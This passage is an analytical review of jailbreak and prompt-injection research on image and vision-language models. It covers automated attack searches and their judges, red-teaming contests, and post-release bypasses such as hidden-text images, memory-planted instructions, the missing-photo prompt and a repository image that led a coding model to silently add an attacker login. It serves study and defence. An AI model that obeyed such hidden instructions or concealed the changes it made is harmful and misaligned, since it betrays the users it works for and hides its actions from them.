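Google's Nano Banana 2 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, both from 2026, did better than the 2023 model DALL·E 3 on nudity but much worse on self-injury and violence. In those two categories, Kharlapenko and colleagues attacked DALL·E 3 with a different prompt writer, a jailbroken GPT-4.1, so the results are not strictly comparable. They switched because the usual writer had found too few violations on DALL·E 3, so the switch is unlikely to explain why the older model looked safer. The newer models may have done worse because they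 draw wounds more convincingly, or because their filters allow more.

The team says it coordinates with affected vendors before publication, but it doesn't report any reply from OpenAI or Google. It is withholding the strategies, the prompts and the unsafe pictures.

### How a search exploits its judge

A judge that wrongly flags harmless answers as harmful inflates the success rate more in a search than in a fixed test, because the search keeps trying until an answer is flagged. Suppose a judge flags 5% of harmless answers, independently each time. With ten tries per request, the search would report success on 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of requests even if the target never gave a harmful answer. An attacker that learns from the scores can make this worse by finding which harmless answers the judge tends to flag.

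Kharlapenko and colleagues showed how large the effect can be. They ran three earlier attackers that learn from a judge's scores, using the original kind of judge, and then rescored the same pictures with their own. One fell from a success rate of 100% to zero. Another, which they had to rebuild from its published description, fell from 55 of 75 prompts to five. The third, RPG-RT, had apparently beaten DALL·E 3 on 17 of 33 prompts, but only three of its 990 images passed the new judge. (The fall from 52% to 0.3% exaggerates the change, because one figure counts prompts and the other images. Three images could come from as many as three prompts, or 9%.)

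Training RPG-RT on the calibrated judge raised its success rate from 0.3% to 1.7% of images, so poor scoring had also made the search less effective. Even the calibrated judge overcounted RISE's successes. RISE's success rate on DALL·E 3 was 13.3% with the human check and would have been 24.4% without it.

The VLM studies checked their judges less thoroughly. Li and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with those of three people on 200 answers and found 91% agreement, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had nine people rate each of 400 conversations, and their judge agreed with the majority on actionable harm 88.5% of the time. Their published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the conversations that people considered harmless.

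If the judge made mistakes at that rate on GPT-5, the true success rate would be between 4% and 5% instead of 13.8%. That estimate is probably too low, because the same judge flagged only 0.6% of GPT-5's answers to plain requests, so it seldom mistakes a refusal for a jailbreak. Mistakes are more likely on long, helpful answers that stop short of anything dangerous, which ten-turn conversations tend to produce. The 46.3% on Claude is more reliable, because real successes were common enough for the ones the judge missed to offset its false alarms.

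Zhao and colleagues report no human check for HACA. A consistently lenient judge could explain its 97.7% success rate on GPT-5, but false alarms accumulated over many tries can't, because most requests needed only one or two queries. One GPT-5 answer they present as harmful covers air filtration, housekeeping and shock-proof packaging for "delicate cargo", and most of it would suit a hotel or a courier firm. The answer may be harmful if the reader knows what the cargo stands for, but it contains little that a criminal couldn't find in a trade manual.

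### New attacks or new combinations

HACA can't discover a new basic technique, because people chose all 30 that it uses. The other systems could in principle, and Li and colleagues say that TreeTeaming did. Their main evidence is the diversity of its strategies. They converted the text of each strategy into a vector, so that similar descriptions lie close together, and measured the average distance between the vectors. Fifteen strategies found against GPT-4o scored 0.275, and a collection of 15 published attack methods scored 0.263.

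The difference is small, and the measure doesn't test novelty. It compares how varied the strategies are within each list, not how far TreeTeaming's strategies are from the published ones. A system that rediscovered all 15 published attacks and described them in more varied language could get the same score. Li and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, which is that the measure uses only text, not pictures.

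Other measures of diversity compare the prompts themselves. TreeTeaming's pictures were less alike than those of earlier systems, and RISE used three to four times as many different word pairs per attempt as RPG-RT, whose prompts stayed close to the human-written examples it started from. Such variety helps a search get past filters that detect familiar wording, but many differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness.

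A more practical test is whether an existing defence stops the new attacks. AdaShield is a standard warning that tells a model to check pictures for harmful content first. On LLaVA, it cut FigStep's success rate from 44% to 6%, but IDEATOR's only from 82% to 73%. On GPT-4o, it cut the success rate of multimodal linkage from 97.8% to 53.6% and that of TreeTeaming from 87.6% to 75.4%. The searches evidently found something that a defence against the older attacks doesn't cover. That could be a new weakness or a mixture of old tricks, including text tricks that a warning about pictures wasn't meant to stop.

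The best candidate for a discovery is what Li and colleagues call attention diversion. When they read through TreeTeaming's successful strategies, they noticed that several put a conspicuous harmless object in the picture. They then added a basket of fruit to FigStep's old images, and the success rate rose from 3.4% to 87.5% on GPT-4o and from zero to 51.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The effect is large for such a small change, and another team should try to reproduce it. The principle wasn't entirely new, because CS-DJ, a published attack in their comparison, already distracted the model with many small pictures. The search seems to have found a much simpler version, and people then recognised what its examples had in common.

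People also supplied much of the direction in other work. Zhang and colleagues defined visual exclusivity themselves and left the planner to work out how to exploit it. By default, their system also draws its final question as a FigStep picture, though they report similar results without this. RISE's instructions already include advice to use indirect, metaphorical or artistic language. When Kharlapenko and colleagues removed that advice and cut the starting strategy to a bare instruction, the success rate on their test system fell from 3.67% to 0.3%. Because they are withholding the strategies that worked, outsiders can't tell whether any of those strategies is a new class of attack.

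## Recruited testers and public contests

To find attacks that no program has been written to try, an organiser can hire a panel of testers or open a contest and pay whoever succeeds. The security company Gray Swan ran a contest on image jailbreaks in spring 2025, and the data company Appen began a panel study a few weeks later. The two had very different rules, which explain much of what each found.

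### A contest with image attacks

According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan tests models for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also runs the Arena, a website where people compete for money by getting models to break their rules. Its Visual Vulnerabilities Challenge ran from 19 March to 20 April 2025, with $60,000 in prizes. The targets were six VLMs under false names such as Klimt and Picasso, and contestants who tried to identify them risked disqualification.

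Gray Swan released new goals each Wednesday for four weeks. One was to make a model state a stranger's occupation from a portrait, with no caveats. Another was to get an exact street address from a photograph of a skyline. Others were to get bomb-making or smuggling advice about a photographed object, or medical advice that would injure the person in a selfie.

Gray Swan's *Visual Vulnerabilities* contest counted a jailbreak only if it relied on the image, so one that would also have worked with the image's text typed out did not count. The typed controls in Azulay and colleagues' experiments use the same idea. Croft's *Picture Perfect Jailbreaks*, Gray Swan's account of the contest, reports that the judges scored each submission for its reliance on the image but doesn't describe any reruns with typed text. The judges may therefore have relied on their own opinion of whether the typed version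 would have worked.

Contestants sent 193,309 messages, or turns, and made 41,233 official submissions. The judges confirmed 14,448 of those submissions as jailbreaks. Croft reports a success rate of 7.5% per turn, and the rate per submission is 35%.

Neither figure measures the chance that an attack works. Contestants sent 4.7 turns for every submission, and many of those turns must have been preparation for a later request, but they count as failures in the 7.5%. The 35% leaves out every attempt that a contestant abandoned, so it mostly measures how often the judges agreed with a contestant who thought an attack had worked.

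The number of separate weaknesses is also much smaller than 14,448. A contestant got credit for each goal only once per model, but any number of contestants could get credit for the same goal using the same method. If each weekly batch had nine goals, as in an example in the rules, there were at most 216 goal-model pairs, with an average of at least about 67 successful breaks each.

Croft gives success rates per turn of about 5.2% for the most resistant model and just over 9.4% for the least resistant, a narrow range compared with those in controlled experiments. But contestants chose which models to attack, and a break on a resistant model paid more because Gray Swan divided a fixed sum for each model among all the breaks on it. If the best contestants concentrated on the hardest models, the gap in success rates would shrink.

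### One template for every goal

The winner, Jay Rana, used one role-play template on every goal, changing a line or two and swapping the picture. The template cast the model as a fictional character whose job required full detail. The dangerous word appeared only in the picture, and the typed message referred to it indirectly. Rana had refined his templates in earlier contests and told Croft that all his techniques from text attacks still applied.

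The picture half of this is the method from Jailbreak in Pieces, and role play is a standard text jailbreak. The winning entry was therefore a skilful combination of known ideas. It added evidence of how widely one combination could work, since the goals had little in common.

The prizes favoured this kind of reuse. The contestants with the most breaks won $41,500 of the $60,000, with ties decided by speed. The judges also scored originality, according to Croft, but no published prize was for a new kind of attack. A contestant with a working template could earn more by trying it on the next goal than by looking for another method. Croft reports that reusable scripts continued to appear throughout the contest.

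Croft also writes that half the models refused a request about a payment when it came without a picture, but complied when the contestant added a fake invoice with an approval stamp. Croft gives no counts for this, but the claim is consistent with the MMJailBench results on official-looking documents.

### What the judges found hard

AI and human judges scored the submissions together and spent more time on optical illusions than on any other category. Contestants showed the models classic illusions, such as two equal lines that look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Even the strongest models confidently misjudged them. The judges then had to decide whether a wrong measurement was a harmless mistake about geometry or a safety failure.

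A model that compares two lines incorrectly hasn't been jailbroken in the usual sense, because developers don't want it to refuse the question. But Gray Swan's rules covered erroneous as well as harmful content, and a misread picture can be dangerous if someone acts on the answer. The judges had similar trouble with faint watermarks, because they couldn't easily tell whether a watermark was part of the user's message.

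The street-address goal went unbroken for longer than one judge had expected. He guessed that the weaker models needed a lot of guidance to do the task at all, while the stronger ones refused to give an address. As in Azulay and colleagues' experiments, counting successful breaks doesn't distinguish misunderstanding from refusal.

### The same attacks as text and as pictures

For *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Ford, Van Doren and Dix of Appen recruited 26 experienced red teamers to write a fixed set of 363 attacks in advance. Each attack had one version with an image and one in text alone, making 726 prompts. The attacks covered illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. The researchers collected answers from four models in May and June 2025. Seventeen annotators then rated the answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), without knowing which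 model had written them.

In a second phase, the team sent the same prompts to a successor of each model, and 12 annotators rated the answers. The two phases together produced 82,256 ratings.

The printed results of the second phase contradict each other. The main text gives success rates of 6.7% with images and 4.3% with text for GPT-4o, and 27.4% and 26.2% for GPT-5. By these figures, both rates rose by more than 20 percentage points, yet the team reports that GPT's rate with text fell by 4 points. The team also writes that text had a higher success rate than images on every older model, but in the figures beside that statement, images had the higher rate on three of the four.

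An appendix lists GPT-4o at 9% with images and 30% with text. These figures fit the reported changes and nearly match the counts of ratings that Ford and colleagues published in 2025, so the older models' figures in the main text are probably wrong. The appendix also has problems. In one table, for example, the log-odds are higher for images, but the probabilities beside them are higher for text.

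The table below uses counts of ratings wherever the team published them. The team gives no separate image and text counts for the newer models, so those figures are success rates from the appendix. Each older model is listed just before its successor.

| Model | Images, any harm | Text, any harm | Both, any harm | Both, moderate harm or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | 19% | 15% |
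| GPT-5 | 27% | 26% | 27% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 20% | 19% | 8% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | 62% | 53% |
| Pixtral Large | 50% | 60% | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Qwen Omni | 35% | 33% | 34% | 27% |

These are shares of individual ratings. Ford and colleagues define their success rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but their printed rates match the share of ratings that were 2 or higher. A rating of 2 means "mildly harmful", with minor or negligible impact, which is a much lower threshold than the full compliance that Azulay and colleagues required.

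Ford and colleagues had expected images to work better than text. In the first phase, text did slightly better overall, and images did better only on Qwen VL Plus. The biggest gap was on GPT-4o, which flatly refused an estimated 83% of the time with images and 40% with text. OpenAI's training on harmful image requests may explain the gap. In the second phase, text and images did about equally well on every model except Pixtral Large, where text still did better.

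However, the comparison provides little evidence about hidden requests, because in 211 of the 363 image prompts the panel put a harmless picture beside harmful typed text, which the model could read as usual. Only 89 prompts had the words inside the picture, and 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless text. Many of the 211 presumably would not have counted in Gray Swan's contest. The pairs also don't match exactly, because the text version sometimes had to name or describe what the picture showed.

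### Did the newer models get worse?

The team concludes that the GPT and Claude models became easier to break between generations. For GPT, this depends on whether mildly harmful responses count as successful attacks. The share of ratings at "mildly harmful" rose from 4% on GPT-4o to 14% on GPT-5, while "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. If only moderate harm or worse counts, the attack success rate on GPT fell slightly.

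A change in how the models decline requests may explain this. Annotators marked flat refusals in 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o but 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5 evidently gives some kind of answer to almost everything, and annotators found some of those answers slightly harmful. A developer that prefers safe answers to refusals might consider the change a success.

Claude's rate rose on both measures. The team attributes the Claude models' low scores to frequent refusals, but it counted flat refusals in only 13% of ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and under 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models mostly gave answers that the annotators considered harmless.

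Even the rise for Claude is uncertain, because a different group of annotators rated the newer answers, and the team doesn't report having that group rate any of the older ones. Annotators disagreed most often over whether to give a 1 or a 2, which is where the study separates failure from success. A slightly stricter second group could have produced much of the increase.

When one of the older models refused a prompt, the red teamers could revise it and try again, so they partly tuned the prompts to the older models but not to the newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A new panel working on those two models might have got more harmful answers from them than these prompts did.

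### How instructions steer the search

Appen gave its panel written guidance that described six attack strategies, such as role play and persuasion, with examples of each. Of the 726 prompts, 722 used one or more of the six, and the panel had little reason to use any other ideas it may have had. Role play was the most common strategy, with 254 prompts. The team estimated that it was also the most effective of the six, though the statistical model behind that estimate did not fully converge.

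In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much such guidance matters. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words. Some did not define harm, while others gave a detailed list of categories.

They then took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human testers, one of them run by Gray Swan. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The broadest versions named only the kind of harm, the next named a subtype, and the most specific named one particular harm. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each version and refined them against five open models, making 22,500 attacks. A judge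 model scored the 20,812 that produced usable answers.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Broad 18.3%, intermediate 16.1%, specific 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four features were statistically significant, but with over 20,000 attacks even small differences usually are. Together, the features explained about 6% of the variation in results.

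The overall figures for level of detail also combine opposite patterns. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only physical harm and 5.3% when they named a particular poison. Models refuse requests about well-known weapons more reliably, and a broad instruction lets the attacker ask for something else. A higher success rate therefore doesn't mean that the exercise found more serious harms.

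The evidence about examples is weaker than it looks because Feffer and colleagues compared original sets that had examples with sets that didn't, rather than adding or removing examples themselves. The averages imply that only two of the five sets contained examples, so anything else those two had in common could account for the difference. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also affects the result for definitions.

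The evidence about the effect of harm type is stronger because the researchers controlled which harm was chosen. Changing the kind of harm typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Feffer and colleagues argue that if a red team finds few problems in some area, this is evidence about the team's instructions as well as about the model.

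The experiment used no images or human testers. People may follow instructions less literally than a language model does, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies with human participants. But the results of Appen's guidance suggest that people also follow instructions fairly closely, at least when writing prompts on request.

### Later contests with images

Several contests since 2025 have included image inputs, but the more recent ones have mostly moved from jailbreaks to attacks on agents (AI systems that take actions). *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025) reports on the ATLAS Challenge 2025, a contest on the safety of multimodal models, and concludes that securing such models remains difficult. The contest's organisers published their code and data.

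In spring 2026, the company AIM Intelligence and South Korea's AI Safety Institute (AISI) ran a contest called Judgement Day. According to AIM Intelligence's *The Judgement Day*, the contest was meant to test whether models take harmful actions or fail to take necessary ones. AIM and AISI's *Red Team Competition* lists eight scenarios, including an emergency ward, an industrial robot and a dam in danger of flooding, each with five target models. All eight scenarios accepted audio, and four also accepted pictures or video.

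These attacks resemble prompt injection more than jailbreaking, but the scoring is relevant to jailbreak contests. DigitalToday's *SK Shieldus' Kim Byeong-hyeon wins Judgement Day AI red team hacking competition* reports that contestants could attack the same scenario in several ways and that the organisers took the variety of their strategies into account. In Gray Swan's image contest, by contrast, a second method for the same goal and model earned no extra points.

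The Judgement Day winner, Kim Byeong-hyeon, used images, audio and video to disrupt the models' decisions, according to his employer, the security company SK Shieldus. Its account includes no success rates, so readers can't tell from it how much each medium contributed.

Gray Swan has also shifted towards agents. In October 2026 it opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections against agents. The contest's sponsors included Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that an attacker might post images to online forums to expose an agent to them.

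The following month, 4,508 people entered Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, and 1,179 of them achieved at least one break. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives an overall success rate of 2.8% per message, ranging from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The lowest rate is far below the 5.2% for the most resistant model in the 2025 contest. This doesn't show that image safety has improved, because the goals were different and Gray Swan doesn't say in its summary whether contestants could use images.

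### What prizes and panels are each good for

A contest can attract people a recruiter would never have considered, such as the lawyer from Melbourne who performed best in the original Arena. Contests are also cheap per jailbreak. Prizes in the image challenge came to about $4 for each confirmed jailbreak, not counting the cost of judging. Contestants have a strong incentive to keep trying after a refusal, and they divide the search among themselves without anyone planning it.

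This supply of testers may not last. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, skilled contestants could usually jailbreak even the better-defended models within about a day. Fredrikson says models have since become much more robust and attacks on agents take more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do the work. He says the Arena's community of about 15,000 hasn't shrunk, but only because the company has worked to keep people engaged.

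Hired testers can work under confidentiality agreements and with models that a company wouldn't show to the public. Like OpenAI's outside experts, vetted participants in Gray Swan's private arenas sometimes attack models without guardrails, while its public contests offer only guarded versions. The same people can do both kinds of testing, since Gray Swan (2025) reports hiring more than ten of its contestants as contractors by June of that year.

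Both arrangements limit what people can look for. Appen's panel worked with three topics and a list of strategies. In the image contest, even a serious harm earned nothing if it fell outside the weekly goals, and Gray Swan banned automated tools. Contestants therefore had little opportunity to try pixel attacks or the kind of search that a determined attacker could run at home. Banning automation makes a contest fairer but its results less representative of real attacks.

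A panel's prompts are most useful for comparing models, because every model gets the same ones. In a contest, the people, goals and effort vary between models and from year to year. Appen could put a 2025 prompt to a later model and see whether the answer had changed. The second phase showed that GPT-4o's large gap between text and images had closed in GPT-5.

But a fixed set can't include attacks that nobody had thought of when the panel wrote it. Even if GPT-5 had given no harmful answers, that would have shown only that 726 attacks from mid-2025 no longer worked. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk promoting the Arena, warns that tests whose attacks don't adapt can create a false sense of security. The speaker had an interest in making that point, but Li and colleagues revived FigStep with a basket of fruit, which supports it.

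Gray Swan now combines the two methods by using attacks from its public contests to test each new model privately. This gives it a fixed set of attacks for comparing models and a source of new ones. The contests are still useful because contestants can adapt to a developer's fixes. NIST and its partners analysed a Gray Swan contest on hijacking agents, with more than 400 participants and 250,000 attempts, and found at least one successful attack on each of the 13 models.

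## Bypasses found after release

Once a model is public, anyone can attack it without a contract, a list of goals or a prize. OpenAI announced GPT-4's image input on 25 September 2023, and within weeks users had posted several ways to mislead it, most of which needed only an image editor.

### GPT-4V's first weeks

Riley Goodside uploaded an image that looked like a blank white square and asked the model what the image said. It contained off-white text telling the model to say it didn't know and to mention a sale at Sephora, a cosmetics chain, and the model did both. Daniel Feldman hid text on a résumé telling the model to recommend hiring the candidate. This also worked, but according to The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image*, it didn't work every time and depended on exactly where he placed the words.

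Both were prompt injections. Goodside and Feldman demonstrated them on their own sessions, but in a real attack, the applicant would be attacking the recruiter who uploads the résumé.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, showed a more damaging bypass. He put instructions in the speech bubbles of a cartoon that made the model write the user's conversation into the web address of a picture on his server. ChatGPT then tried to load the picture, which sent him the conversation. Willison's *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (2023) explains that Rehberger had told OpenAI in April that ChatGPT could leak data by loading outside pictures. The image input gave attackers a new way to exploit a flaw that OpenAI had known about for six months. The flaw was in the app, so OpenAI could have fixed it without changing the model.

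Andrew Burkard's attack was a jailbreak, although The Decoder calls all of these attacks prompt injections. GPT-4V wasn't supposed to describe people in photographs, but it made fun of OpenAI's executives when Burkard presented a photograph of them as a painting. Other users got the model to read CAPTCHAs, which it normally refused to do, by placing them inside innocent pictures. Lakera's *The Beginner's Guide to Visual Prompt Injections* describes this trick, which was also a jailbreak because the user was the one breaking the rules.

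OpenAI's screenshot tests before launch would probably have missed all of these, because they measured refusals of known text jailbreaks. Goodside and Feldman asked for nothing forbidden. A model is allowed to recommend a job candidate, so measuring refusals can't show that it followed the résumé's instructions instead of the recruiter's. Burkard's trick depended on mislabeling a photograph, so it had no text version that OpenAI could have turned into a screenshot.

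The research literature wouldn't have helped much either. The Stack's *OpenAI faces novel jailbreak risks with GPT-4v image service* pointed out that Qi and colleagues had published their pixel attack on 16 August, more than a month before the launch. That attack required a powerful graphics processor and access to a model's weights, while the users' attacks were far easier and worked on the commercial product. Neither Willison nor The Decoder reported a response from OpenAI at the time.

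### Planted memories and nude pictures of real people

The best-documented discoveries of 2026 come from Mindgard, a British company that sells red teaming. It published three findings about image generators in the first seven months of the year.

| Finding | Found | Reported to developer | Made public | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude images of real people, ChatGPT | 1 January | 28 January | 19 February | OpenAI said it had fixed a bug |
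| Altered joke prompt, ChatGPT | Early May | May | June | Automated reply, then new safeguards after the BBC asked |
| Same prompt, Grok | 11 June | 12 June | 14 July | Automated reply only |

The dates in the first row come from Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). Mindgard waited nearly four weeks before telling OpenAI, then gave it 22 days before publishing.

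The attack in Mindgard's *Bypassing Image Safeguards in ChatGPT* (2026) used a feature unrelated to images, ChatGPT's ability to save notes about a user and read them at the start of every later conversation. The researchers got ChatGPT to save instructions they had extracted from Nano Banana, Google's rival image generator. These told the language model to forward every image request and leave the decision to a later safety check. ChatGPT filters what users type, but it seems to have treated its own saved notes as trustworthy.

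That disabled the first layer of the safety stack. The output filter still blocked pictures, but the researchers could now keep trying, and they got some nude images through by exploiting a delay in the filter. ChatGPT was more likely to edit a picture that had already passed the filter. The researchers changed poses, added props, and finally put the faces of well-known people on nude bodies. They used only the consumer app with a normal subscription, and they withheld the images of real people.

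Nano Banana's instructions are reasonable enough in their original setting. A developer may well want the language model to stop screening requests if a specialised filter will check the picture anyway. But in ChatGPT, the same instructions left only one check, which the attacker could try to get past as many times as they liked.

OpenAI has not described a test of this kind. The attack came before Images 2.0, which OpenAI released on 21 April. In its *System Card* (2026) for that version, OpenAI wrote that its monitor checks all the text and images supplied to the image generation tool. A saved note goes to the language model, so the monitor may never check it. OpenAI doesn't mention saved memory in the card, even though Mindgard had reported the problem almost three months earlier. OpenAI may have tested the fix without publishing the result.

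OpenAI told Mindgard that it had implemented a fix and that producing such images "should no longer be possible". In June, the researchers told the BBC that they could still make nude deepfakes by an alternative method, and demonstrated it with a new picture. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) instead describes the method as a tweak to the same prompt. A tweak would mean that the fix was too narrow, while a separate method would mean that OpenAI had left another route open. On either account, OpenAI's assurance about the images proved wrong within a few months.

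### A request to restore a missing photograph

The second finding began as a joke in which people asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photograph without attaching one. ChatGPT invented a picture instead of pointing out that the photograph was missing, and the results were often strange or frightening. Android Authority credited the discovery to Kris Kashtanova, who had posted it on X.

After Jim Nightingale, a researcher at Mindgard, changed a word or two in a prompt, ChatGPT produced realistic pictures of bloodied bodies and captive women, some of them sexualised. The attack used no image and exploited how ChatGPT responded when an expected one was missing.

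The dates are less certain than those for the first finding. Mindgard says in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* that it audited the viral prompt in early May. Android Authority covered the joke only in June, so either the joke had been circulating for some time or Kashtanova wasn't the first to find it. Mindgard is also the source for the claim that it reported the problem in May and got only an automated reply. OpenAI's statement to the BBC neither disputes this nor mentions a report from Mindgard. It refers to "investigating this trend" and to additional safeguards against that type of prompt. Malwarebytes dates Mindgard's write-up to 22 June, but the BBC had already quoted from it by 18 June.

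OpenAI seems to have tried twice to block the prompt. The researchers believed that the first attempt came before the BBC got in touch, and that small changes to the prompt defeated it. They said variants still worked after the second set of safeguards. In its July post, Mindgard guessed that OpenAI had added a simple classifier for the prompt's wording. That would fit what the researchers saw, but they couldn't see inside the system.

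The prompt presumably got past the first check because a request to repair a photograph doesn't mention a forbidden subject. The output check's failure is harder to explain, because that check is supposed to inspect the finished picture regardless of what the user typed, and ChatGPT itself labelled one of the pictures as the aftermath of a grim crime scene.

In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, the image check alone missed about one in eight forbidden pictures, compared with one in 25 for the two checks together. This suggests that a prompt giving the other check nothing to detect roughly triples the share of forbidden pictures that get through. If misses were independent, someone who got the model to draw ten forbidden pictures this way would have a 74% chance of seeing at least one.

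OpenAI's rules may make gore especially hard to filter. They allow extreme gore in some contexts, such as news, history and art, and a picture of a body may not show which context it comes from. Blocking every such picture would also block a lot of legitimate work.

OpenAI doesn't mention testing Images 2.0 on a request with a missing attachment. One of its private test prompts might have resembled the joke, but a person trying to get a violent picture will usually ask for violence in some form, and probably wouldn't think to leave out an attachment.

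The September card for Images 2.5 doesn't show whether the problem is gone. OpenAI reports that 1.93% of its violence and gore prompts led to a forbidden picture from Images 2.0. Of the two newer models, Sunburst had a rate of 0.64% and Flare 1.93%. These percentages fit a set of 467 prompts, which would mean nine, three and nine forbidden pictures, respectively. The differences aren't statistically significant, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it added anything like Mindgard's prompt to the set.

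### What the model was asked for

Mindgard emphasises that it never requested violence and that ChatGPT chose the subject "of its own volition". Critics call this misleading because a prompt to ignore restrictions when restoring a photograph implies that the photograph is disturbing, so a disturbing image is a sensible guess at the missing picture. Malwarebytes writes that the technique worked by persuading ChatGPT that the original was extremely graphic, which is closer to the critics' account than to Mindgard's.

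The critics have a fair point about the word "volition", but it doesn't excuse the result, because OpenAI's filters are meant to catch requests made by hinting too. Their objection mostly affects how worried ordinary users should be. Someone who tried the original joke might get an unpleasant surprise, but the worst pictures came from prompts a researcher had deliberately altered.

### The same prompt on Grok

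A week before the BBC's story appeared, Mindgard found that the prompt also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. Mindgard waited 32 days after reporting the problem before publishing. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reports that SpaceXAI didn't respond to Axios' request for comment.

Axios had seen the prompt and a video of it working the previous weekend. But when its reporter tried the prompt, Grok refused repeatedly. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

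It is also less clear that this was a jailbreak. SpaceXAI warns in Grok's terms of service that suggestive or coarse requests may lead to sexual or violent responses, so it evidently tolerates some of this material. But the prompt contained no such request, and Mindgard describes some of the results as gory pictures of dead women. Without a statement from SpaceXAI, nobody outside the company can be sure which pictures it meant Grok to refuse.

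Grok's pictures looked like horror films or magazine shoots, while ChatGPT's looked like leaked crime-scene photographs. Mindgard takes this as evidence of what each model tends to produce when its restrictions fail. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, suggested to Axios that the training material could be the cause.

Another explanation is that the researchers saw only the pictures that each company's filters let through. In OpenAI's September test on Images 2.0, the safety stack missed about 2% of the sexual material it should have stopped and about 10% of the violent material. Even if ChatGPT had drawn equal numbers of sexual and violent pictures, the violent ones would have reached the user far more often. Mindgard also gives no counts for either product, so the contrast may partly reflect which pictures its staff remembered.

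### Pictures that carried the attack

Neither of Mindgard's methods on ChatGPT relied on uploading a picture to deceive the model. The clearest public case from 2026 of an attack delivered through a picture was InkJect, a prompt injection that DeepKeep, an Israeli-founded security company, announced in July.

*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes an attack that uses an image with hidden instructions, placed in a public code repository. When a developer asks an AI model to build something using that repository, the model reads the image in the process. In one test, the developer wanted a simple information page for a website. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials that the attacker would know, and didn't mention it.

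Some of the hidden instructions were white text on a white background, much as in Goodside's demonstration almost three years earlier. DeepKeep also found that skewing the text was enough to defeat scanners based on optical character recognition (OCR), though the model could still read it. This weakness can be expected when a filter and a model read the same picture with different software. OpenAI had relied on an OCR-based filter for GPT-4V.

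DeepKeep named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. Its chief technology officer said that models that would flag and refuse the attack as text could be manipulated by the same instruction in an image. Azulay and colleagues made the same comparison with their typed controls, but Davison gives no numbers for DeepKeep's and says only that success rates varied between models. DeepKeep told OpenAI and Anthropic, and Davison doesn't report a reply from either. Later that month, *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) reported similar research in which an image file could lead coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

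A case from October is closer to a jailbreak by an ordinary user. After a French politician posted an altered photograph of a Muslim woman with her hijab removed, the Guardian tested whether chatbots would make such an edit. The test picture was AI-generated, so there was no real victim. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok made the edit when asked, while Gemini refused on the grounds that it couldn't alter a real person's appearance without consent. When the Guardian asked it to make the woman look more "western" instead, Gemini removed the hijab.

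The bypass required an uploaded picture, but it succeeded because of the new wording. Gemini apparently detected the request to remove a head covering but not a request that would have the same effect. It is unclear whether ChatGPT and Grok broke any rule, as their developers may not forbid the edit. All four companies, including Anthropic, declined to comment. Anthropic's model Claude can't edit images, but said it wouldn't make such a change.

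Journalists found this bypass with two short requests and no technical skill. They were looking because of a news event, which suggests one way public testing differs from a red team's plan. Few people listing harmful edits in advance would have started with the hijab, but it was an obvious thing to try after the politician's post.

### From single cases to rates

A case report can prove that a bypass exists, and the evidence for Mindgard's two ChatGPT findings is strong. OpenAI called the first a bug and added safeguards after the second, and the BBC saw many of the pictures. The evidence for the Grok finding is weaker, consisting of a video and the company's own account. Almost all the evidence for InkJect is DeepKeep's own account.

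None of these reports gives a success rate. Mindgard mentions "sufficient attempts" and numerous explicit images over several sessions, but doesn't say how many attempts failed. Without a success rate, the disagreement between Axios and Mindgard is hard to resolve. Suppose the prompt worked on Grok one time in 20. A reporter who tried it ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing only refusals, while a researcher who tried it 100 times would almost certainly succeed, and both could describe their results accurately. SpaceXAI could also have blocked the prompt between the two tests, and the published evidence can't distinguish these explanations. Some people who tried the ChatGPT prompt after the story broke were told that no image was attached, which is equally hard to interpret.

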